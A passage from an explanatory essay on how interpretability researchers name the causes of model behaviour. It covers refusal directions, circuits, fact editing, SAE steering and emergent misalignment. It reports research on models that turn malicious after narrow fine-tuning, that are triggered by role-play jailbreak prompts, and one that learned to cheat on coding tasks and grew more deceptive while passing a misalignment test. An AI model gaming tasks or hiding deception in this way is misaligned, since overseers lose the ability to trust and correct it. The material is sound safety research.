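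Joad and colleagues steered the models with each direction on 25 requests and sorted the responses by the reason they gave. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent cited an unclear request, and with the direction for help with crimes, 88 per cent cited safety or ethics. In Llama and Qwen, however, the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced refusals about safety.

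A model presumably refuses one request and not another because it classes the first as harmful, but this judgement seems to have its own direction, separate from the refusal direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the harmfulness direction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last word of the user's request, the activations group by whether the request is harmful. By the end of the full prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they group by whether the model is going to refuse.

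These groupings are first-rung evidence. Simple steering doesn't separate the two directions, because strengthening either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. The blog post version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes an experiment that does separate them. The researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "No" or "Certainly". The model normally replied "No" for harmless requests. Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

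The first half of this result is more convincing. "Certainly" is the opposite of what a model says when it refuses, so the harmfulness direction must do something other than promote refusal. The second half is harder to interpret because "No" is a typical refusal word. Steering the model towards refusal would make "No" more likely even if it also changed how the model classed the request. One reader commented that a model that was truly refusing would decline to answer the question, whereas "No" answers it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model more likely to produce refusal words. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two replies, the steered model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No".

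Even so, Zhao and colleagues report that a model may refuse a request that it classes as harmless. In such a case, strong activity along the refusal direction, rather than the harmfulness of the request, can explain the refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether refusal depends on a model's representation of harm in particular or of morality more broadly. The main experiment used the open model OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of matched requests. It patched activations from one request in each pair into the other, first along a single harm direction and then along a larger set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. Patching the larger set had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but its effect on refusal levelled off at about the same level as patching the harm direction alone. About three-quarters of what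 influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions.

So harm is a better explanation than morality in general for which requests OLMo-3 refuses, though it is far from a complete one. Other models may differ. A less thorough comparison suggested that Llama's refusals depend on broader moral content, and the results for Qwen were inconclusive.

We can also ask why a chat model refuses requests that it would not have refused earlier in its training. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3's refusal direction with the nearest equivalent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, so the earlier model had at most a weak precursor. Post-training is therefore a better candidate for the cause of the change than the refusal direction, which is part of what post-training produced.

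## Could another component have been named on the same evidence?

A researcher who names one direction as the cause of refusal has chosen to describe the model in terms of directions, rather than neurons or attention heads, and has picked this direction over several others that also control refusal. The choice of unit comes first because it determines which components the researcher can pick.

### Choosing the units

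Suppose that a layer has two neurons with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that the output is

$$y = a_1 + a_2$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the output is $y = a_1 + a_2$. In terms of neurons, the output has two equal causes. But the sum $s = a_1 + a_2$ and the difference $d = a_1 - a_2$ describe the layer just as fully, and in those terms $s$ is the only cause, because $y = s$. The network is the same under either description, and an experimenter can change $s$ without changing $d$ by raising both activations by the same amount.

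Whenever an output is a weighted sum of activations, one direction accounts for all of it, however many neurons are involved. So finding a single direction that controls a behaviour is less surprising than finding a single neuron that does. It can still be a real discovery, because the later layers of a language model do much more than add, and a direction that works on one prompt might have failed on another.

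Mueller and colleagues compare the units that researchers use. Their main points are:

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layer | There are few to search | It carries many kinds of information, and changing it has side effects |
| Attention head | There are few to search, and they show how information moves between tokens | It almost always has several roles |
| Neuron | Researchers can test every one | It often responds to unrelated things |
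| Set of neurons | It can capture neurons that work together | $n$ neurons form $2^n$ sets |
| Direction | It can match a single concept | There are infinitely many, and finding a good one takes extra training or labelled data |
| Learned feature | Researchers can find it without a hypothesis, and it is often readable | The autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, and labels take work and can be wrong |

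Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best unit depends on the goal. Learned features are a good start for someone with no idea how a model produces a behaviour, while neurons, heads or layers may be enough for someone who only wants to know where to look.

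The choice of unit can also change the finding. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large units, such as whole MLP blocks, with circuits made of neurons. The large-unit circuits stay much the same across examples of a task, but unrelated tasks share most of the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits differ between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. A researcher might therefore conclude that the model has one general mechanism after looking only at blocks, or a different mechanism for every prompt after looking only at neurons.

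### Is the choice of units subjective?

Causal methods start from a list of variables and can't show whether the list is a good one. Some critics infer that the choice of variables will always be subjective. For instance, the question of whether obesity causes early death has no definite answer until someone specifies how people would lose the weight, since exercise, surgery and illness have different effects. The claim that an attention head makes a model truthful is similarly indefinite until someone decides whether an outdated answer counts as untruthful, which they can only do by reading examples. On this view, researchers should publish their definitions and labelled examples so that others can repeat or dispute them.

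The argument is convincing for labels such as "truthful", but less so for components. An experimenter can set a neuron to an exact value, and someone else can repeat the experiment. Two researchers who disagree about what to call the neuron will still measure the same effect on the probability of "Austin".

Woodward answers that some variables serve causal inquiry better than others. It should be clear what it means to intervene on a variable, and the effect shouldn't depend on how we intervene. If one kind of cholesterol causes heart disease and another doesn't, a drug that raises total cholesterol may or may not harm patients, depending on which kind it raises. We would therefore do better to treat the two kinds as separate variables. The overall activity of a layer is a poor variable for the same reason: a researcher can raise it in many ways, with different effects. In the two-neuron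 example, $s$ is a good variable because raising it by one raises the output by one, whichever neuron the experimenter uses.

Standards like these can conflict, and they matter only to someone who wants to find causes. But given that aim, researchers can test whether a variable meets them. The choice of units therefore depends on the researcher's purpose, but it is less arbitrary than the word "subjective" suggests.

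### Three switches and a light

After choosing a type of unit, researchers still have to decide which units to name. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe two strategies for explaining a behaviour. Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what it computes. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out. In both strategies, each step can have more than one answer.

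A small network of logic gates can show all four cases. Three switches control a light, which is on when an odd number of switches are up. Inside the network:

- Two identical neurons are each on when switches 1 and 2 differ, and gate G is on when at least one of these neurons is.
- Gate E is on when switches 2 and 3 differ.
- Gate F is on when switch 2 is up.
- The light is on when an odd number of G, E and F are on.

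We can delete either of the twin neurons and the light still works for all eight settings of the switches, so more than one circuit produces the behaviour.

One circuit can also be interpreted in more than one way. We can say that E signals a difference between switches 2 and 3 by being on, or signals a match by being off, and describe the rest of the circuit to fit either interpretation.

More than one algorithm matches the network. We could decide whether the light should be on by comparing switches 1 and 2 and then using switch 3, or by comparing switches 2 and 3 and then using switch 1. If we patch G with its value from another setting of the switches, the light does exactly what the first method predicts, and if we patch E instead, it does exactly what the second predicts.

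Finally, one algorithm can have more than one location. The result of comparing switches 1 and 2 is in G, but also in the twin neurons, as long as we patch both neurons together.

Méloux and other colleagues had earlier looked for such cases in toy networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several incompatible explanations passed the usual tests under both strategies, even when the network's weights were random.

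### How far more tests can narrow the choice

The blog series "Which Circuit is it?" repeats part of this work and then examines whether stricter tests would leave only one circuit. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* describes a network trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and ten connections, so there are at most 1,024 ways to choose which connections to keep. Several different sets of neurons gave the right output for all four inputs, and each set could be wired in more than one way. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow these to one, because some circuits had the same number of connections in different places.

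The researchers then compared the two best sets of neurons, circuits 34 and 44. Adding noise to the inputs, or using inputs far outside the normal range, didn't clearly favour either. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, they changed neurons inside each circuit and checked whether the full network responded in the same way. Circuit 34 did slightly better. For both circuits, forcing the neurons outside the circuit to extreme values disrupted the behaviour, so the excluded neurons mattered more than either explanation implied.

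In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the researchers treated each circuit as a single component and swapped it between runs on different inputs. Several circuits had perfect scores for both necessity and sufficiency. Circuit 34 ranked first only when the researchers also tested what the rest of the network could do. Even then, all the ways of wiring circuit 34 remained tied.

The evidence comes from a single toy network, and the result depended on how the researchers trained it. When they trained it without noise, one circuit performed better on noisy inputs and another on unusual ones. Still, the experiments suggest that testing a named component more thoroughly may not rule out other candidates, and that researchers may learn more by testing the parts they left out.

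### Rival neurons in language models

Toy networks could be unusual, so it matters whether language models have the same problem. The interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change needs, and whether other neurons could also produce it. He used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer, the model has to identify Simba as the main character, then Scar as his father's killer.

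For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model favour the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The full group was rarely necessary, and in some cases a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

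The number of rivals depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer. Suppose each of 12 neurons takes 1 point off the right answer's lead. If the lead is 1.5 points, any two neurons are enough to change the answer, and there are 66 pairs to choose from. If the lead is 9.5 points, it takes ten neurons, and any two sets of ten must overlap. Each set looks hard to replace only in the second case, even though the neurons have the same effects in both. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Non-overlapping sets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a small lead and in 4 of 13 with a large one, although he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

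These counts could be too low, because Yavuz looked for alternatives only among the 12 neurons he had already chosen. On the other hand, he identified the non-overlapping sets from the model's scores for the two answers and didn't check what the model would write.

In another of his experiments, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons could be carrying information about the capital, or they could be a background condition for the right answer, as oxygen is for a fire. The comparison with random neurons cannot distinguish these accounts. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about *other* capitals also had almost no effect, and the neurons were nearly equally active on every question, so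 they seem closer to a background condition.

### Different circuits or different samples?

Researchers who search for circuits also have to choose a search method, a way of ablating components, a score and a size. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven such choices on GPT-2 small and the "Mary and John" task, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of the pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale also used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the model does the task and how many attention heads and MLPs it uses. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, named the early layers, and the next, at 28 per cent, named the late layers.

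The overlap is low partly because the circuits differed in size, from 10 connections to 10,000. If a circuit of 10 lies entirely inside a circuit of 1,000, the two share only 1 per cent of their combined connections. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only whether they pointed mainly to early, middle or late layers, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore agree more often than random circuits do, but two competent researchers could still name different parts of the same model.

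Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, offer a more reassuring explanation of why circuits differ. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later sees A B C and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that were rarer or more common in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, which suggests that the models had not specialised. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance.

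Even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues suggest that this happens because the search removes connections one at a time, so when either of two connections would do, a small chance difference determines which one stays. The circuits would then be different samples from a set of equally good answers. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished them.

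Mahale considered this explanation but rejected it for his own circuits, because their behaviour agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The two findings are compatible, because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the input, while Mahale changed the method and used a different model and task. Finding two different circuits therefore doesn't show that a model has two mechanisms. Researchers first have to check whether each circuit works where the other does.

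### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for how many there were, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

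Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has similar false positives. They ran film reviews through an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. Several patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this better than chance. They also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly readable features in random networks, and a proof that current methods for matching algorithms to networks can in general produce explanations of random networks.

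Their basic remedy is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network. If $b$ of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

One test compared BERT with 20 random copies. Every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

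With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding fails at the usual threshold of 0.05 if even one copy does as well as the trained network. The later layers tended to beat the random copies by more, so the negative result for sentiment may partly reflect the small number of copies.

Méloux and colleagues also consider beating a random network a very weak test, and they want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives. Specific alternatives matter most for steering and ablation, because a random network doesn't name state capitals. The "say a capital" neuron would therefore easily pass a comparison with random networks, and passing would reveal little about its function.

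### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest treating explanation as a problem in statistics. Researchers would state which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ predicts})\big]$$

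where each $q$ is a question such as "What happens if we patch this neuron?" and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The problem is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error.

The switches and the light show that whether there is a single best explanation partly depends on the units an explanation may use. If every step must correspond to a single gate, the method that compares switches 1 and 2 and then brings in switch 3 is wrong as an explanation, because it leaves out E, and changing E alone switches the light on or off. The rival method fails in the same way because it leaves out G. But if a step can be spread over two gates, both methods correctly predict the result of every possible patch. Switch 3 is up when just one of E and F is on and down otherwise, so E and F together can stand for switch 3. G and F together can likewise stand for switch 1.

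Many researchers would reply that they don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues take a pragmatic view, in which explanations are models that help people predict and control a system, and different purposes call for different models. If two explanations make the same predictions, an engineer can use either.

This reply is sound as long as the explanations agree wherever someone uses them. The blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a system with two variables that are always equal on the tested inputs. Only one of them affects the output. A simplified model that names the other can still pass a standard formal test, because the test requires only that *some* change to the system match each change to the model. But the simplified model makes a wrong prediction when the two variables differ. One commenter suggested attaching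 a condition to such an explanation, in this case that the two variables are equal. That would prevent the wrong prediction, but as the post's author replied, it wouldn't make the explanation a good account of how the system works.

The pragmatic reply also gives up some of what researchers claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that a component's indirect effect is identifiable, meaning it has one correct value once researchers have fixed the model, the prompts and the intervention. Finding a second component with an equally large effect doesn't change that value, so the first is still *a* cause. But the size of the effect doesn't establish that the mechanism is in that component, because another set of components may be an equally good candidate. To call it "the mechanism", researchers need an argument that rules out the other candidates.

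An engineer who wants to control a model's behaviour may need to know which other components could produce it. One component that works is enough to make the model produce the behaviour, but to make sure it never does, the engineer has to know about every other set of components that could produce it.

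## Does the right choice depend on what the claim is for?

The cause worth naming may depend on who is asking, as in Collingwood's car crash. Someone who wants to explain a language model's behaviour may have reason to name a different component from someone who wants to change it. Factual recall is a good test of this, because researchers have measured both where a model recalls a fact and where they can best overwrite it.

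### Finding a fact and changing it

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) reports a method for finding the neurons that express a particular fact. When the researchers turned these neurons down or up, the model expressed the fact more weakly or more strongly. They also made first attempts to update and erase facts by changing the neurons.

A year later, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing. A researcher runs a model on "The Space Needle is in the city of", once normally and once with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about. They then patch the normal activations for one token, at a few neighbouring layers, into the noisy run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores:

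$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the normal run and 0.001 on the noisy one. If copying some activations raised it to 0.462, that would restore half of the lost probability.

Averaged over many facts, tracing pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The researchers also had an editing method, ROME, which treats an MLP's weight matrix $W$ as a memory. The matrix turns a vector $k$, which stands for the subject, into a vector $v$, which carries the fact. ROME makes a small change $\Delta$ so that

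$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v^*$$

where $v^*$ leads to the new answer. Edits worked best at about the places that tracing had picked out, and the researchers took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

Instead of comparing averages, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked one fact at a time. If tracing locates one fact at layer 17 and another at layer 5, editing layer 17 should work better for the first fact than for the second. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

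The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was near zero at most layers, and −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation in scores for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most clearly linked to editing success in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise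 in the subject. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than elsewhere.

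Another possible explanation is that tracing is a poor guide to where a model stores a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. The weights don't change with the wording, so at most one of these can be the layer that stores the fact. Each could still be the layer that mattered most for its own prompt. The evidence is only a few examples, but it suggests that tracing is better at showing which layer matters in a particular run than at showing where the model stores a fact.

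Later work mostly supports Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a follow-up with more models and set-ups also found that the choice of layer predicts editing success better than tracing does. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Park and Jo studied models that fill in masked tokens step by step instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the same region as in left-to-right models. The best layers to edit overlapped with this region but didn't match it, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them.

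They also found that editing the same location can give different results. Edits to one-token answers worked in both kinds of model, but edits to longer answers failed much more often in the masked diffusion models. These models may fill in "Inter" before "Miami", but the researchers had optimised the edit only for the state where both words were missing. When they also optimised it for partly filled states, they recovered most of the lost performance.

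*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result more favourable to tracing. In Gemma 3, the layers that tracing selected did better than the last three layers on four of five measures, including one test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9). But the last three layers are a weak baseline, so beating them doesn't show that tracing finds the best layers.

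Inferring a location from a successful intervention is no safer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best way to make a model more truthful by changing each one alone. For five of them, changing that single head worked as well as changing the larger set tested earlier, yet none of the five was a good place to read off whether a statement was true.

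### Making a deletion last

Where information is stored may matter more to someone who wants to remove it permanently. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested this by planting information in weights they had chosen in advance. They continued training two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of six groups of invented people. Training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups.

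One study tested whether a method changed the right weights by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target set had a higher change score than one from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the target weights scored 0.915.

SimNPO, the best-targeted existing method, was nearly as good as the informed method at making the model stop giving the addresses. But when the researchers trained the models a little more, on other people's details, and asked for each deleted address 200 times, they recovered more of the addresses after SimNPO than after the informed method. For phone numbers and driving licences, the two methods resisted recovery equally well.

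So changing the right weights mattered more for keeping an answer from returning than for stopping it initially, at least for email addresses. This also helps explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing didn't help erase facts. They checked the model's answers immediately after each edit, and they could only estimate where each fact was. Boglioni and colleagues knew the location because they had chosen it, and they acknowledge that ordinary training may spread a memory much more widely.

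Estimated locations can sometimes help too. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that certain MLP layers were important for making a model forget particular people without damaging its other knowledge. To find these layers, the researchers combined tracing with weight transplants between models and checks for interference, because a layer can help recall a fact without being a good place to edit it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise treats evidence about location as one input in choosing which weights to change.

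### Detecting a concept and producing it

Features raise a similar problem. A feature can respond to a concept in the text a model reads, or it can push the model to write about that concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave sparse autoencoder (SAE) features a separate score for each role. They first used each feature's weights to list the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

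For the output score, they turned the feature up sharply after the words "In my experience," and found the token on the list that the model now ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ among $V$ possible tokens and probability $p$, the output score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for hair in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

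In the two Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues studied, few features scored well on both detecting their tokens and producing them. Features in the first half of the layers mostly detected their tokens, and features in the last third mostly produced them. Someone who picks a feature because it activates on the right text will therefore often pick a poor one for steering.

Choosing features by output score gave better results. Generated texts contained on average about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the highest-scoring features. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because the score and the test use the same list.

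A fairer test is AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model grades the steered text for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. Selecting features raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (about 1.2). Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against the lower scores reported in the AxBench paper. The higher averages cover only the features that passed the selection, so they don't show that the method can steer towards every concept. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

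The same split appears without sparse autoencoders. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. To see why the best detector might be a poor lever, suppose that positive reviews raise one number in the model's activations by 2 and another by 1. The first number varies a lot among reviews of the same kind (a variance of 4), and the second varies little (0.25). If the two vary independently, the formula that Sadeghi and Becker use weights each number by

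$$\frac{\text{difference between the averages}}{\text{variance} + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the weights are 0.5 and 4. The detector relies mostly on the second number because it is less noisy. Pushing the model along this detector's direction would mostly change the second number, although positive and negative reviews differ more in the first. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights approach a ratio of 2 to 1, which matches how the two kinds of review differ.

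Sadeghi and Becker varied $\lambda$ and compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the plain difference between the averages as the best directions for detection were. But the exact best direction for steering depended on the layer and the texts.

Scores based on a feature's activity can have the opposite sign to the feature's effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares coefficients used to pick out features with the effects of making very small changes to those features. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and had the opposite sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the test. Larger changes might have different effects.

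Labels based on when a feature is active can also miss part of what the feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered models with features labelled as disclaimers in which a model says it is an AI. This could switch Qwen to a contemplative voice and Gemma to a collective "we".

How well a feature detects a topic is still some guide to how well it steers the model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to topics using the tags people put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With these labels and a filter based on the output score, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model with less compute. They report that even features selected only by how well they matched the tags had a surprisingly strong effect on their topics. A good detector is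 therefore a reasonable first candidate for steering, but researchers need to test it by steering with it.

### Three causes of one malicious answer

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

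The OpenAI team looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after this training. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's average activity had risen on 44 test prompts, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. They steered the original model with each of these, and selected the ten that most increased malicious answers while leaving at least 90 per cent of responses coherent.

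The most effective feature ranked tenth by how much its activity had risen. It responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, in the style of a comic villain, and turning it down made the retrained models less malicious. The nine features whose activity had risen more were not among the final ten, so here too the features that changed most were not the best for control.

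Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a normal model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought them almost back to normal. The features may well predate the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a set of persona directions that researchers extracted before any such training and tested against random directions.

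Wang and colleagues reversed the behaviour with a little more training. They took a model that had become misaligned after 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each. Only 0.1 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned. However, the model retrained on health advice ended up more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the misalignment from spreading to other subjects, but it hadn't fully undone the model's training to write insecure code.

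What caused the malicious answers depends on what someone wants to do about them:

| Aim | Cause to name | Evidence from the OpenAI study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent them | Wrong answers in the training data | Models trained on correct answers did not become malicious. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad |
| Detect them | The toxic persona feature | Its change in activity separated every misaligned model from the aligned ones, and it rose when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, before the model gave any malicious answers in the tests |
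| Trigger them | The prompt | The feature is strongly active on prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character |

The evidence for the prompt is the least direct, because it shows what activates the feature but not how often such prompts lead to a malicious answer. The three claims are compatible. Bad data makes the feature more active, the feature makes malicious answers more likely, and the prompt affects whether the model gives one in a particular case.

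An answer can still be wrong for its purpose. Suppose a developer blames the misalignment on a lack of safety training. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o without safety training on the same bad examples, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so adding safety training first would not have prevented the problem. When they rewarded a different model for bad answers, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it, so the diagnosis would have been partly right.

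Someone who wants to detect a problem can use a component that doesn't cause it. A barometer, for example, warns of a storm without causing it. The toxic persona feature would work just as well for detection if it had no effect on the model's answers. It counts as a cause because of separate evidence that steering with it changes those answers.

Even as a cause, the feature explains some kinds of misbehaviour better than others. Turning it up made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, so a researcher would have to name a different feature to explain why a model gives false answers. Turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did make GPT-4o less accurate. Features for sarcasm also tended to be active in models retrained on obviously wrong advice, while models retrained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement.

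Someone might also ask where the persona came from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages from a collection used to train models and found that stories about villains and domination best matched the features they had steered with. Such stories are a plausible cause, but to confirm this, researchers would have to train a model without them and see whether the features still appeared.

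### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

If the right component depends on the purpose, researchers might do better to ask what helps with that purpose than to search for "the" cause. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for "pragmatic interpretability". As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose a measurable task on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal. They should then judge their methods by how the model then behaves, with less weight on internal measures such as how readable an autoencoder's features are.

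The experiments on facts and features support this advice. Tracing gave a plausible picture of where a model recalls a fact, but using it to choose which layers to edit helped very little. Readable labels misled people about what features do. In both cases, trying the intervention was a better guide than the internal measure.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task doesn't show when it will carry over to another. Several accounts of a model's internals may lead to success on the test task, and some of them may fail on the task that matters. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. They cite edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and detectors built from sparse autoencoders that fail on unfamiliar data.

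They do accept that different purposes need different amounts of detail. Sorting inputs into two classes works with almost any reversible linear mixture of the relevant directions, because mixing them leaves the classes just as easy to separate. Steering may only require finding the group of directions that related concepts share, but editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements.

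A pragmatist could answer that a misleading test should be replaced with a better one. The deletion experiments partly support this. SimNPO looks nearly as good as the method that targeted the weights storing someone's email address if researchers only ask whether the model has stopped giving the address. Retraining the model and asking again was a harder practical test, and it exposed the difference without anyone examining the model's internals. But someone who knew that SimNPO had mostly missed the relevant weights would have had reason to expect the failure before running that test. Such knowledge matters most when a developer can't test the relevant conditions in advance.

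Wang and colleagues chose the toxic persona feature because it controlled openly malicious answers, but it was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment, although it had become more deceptive. They say their search was relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that brought it out, and were comparing a model before and after brief training. They don't know how well the method would work on misbehaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

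## Does naming one component narrow what researchers test?

Once a paper names a component, later researchers have something definite to test, but they may pay less attention to the rest of the model. Philosophers and psychologists have described several ways this could happen. Research on how language models learn from examples is a good place to check whether it does.

### Simplifying the surroundings first

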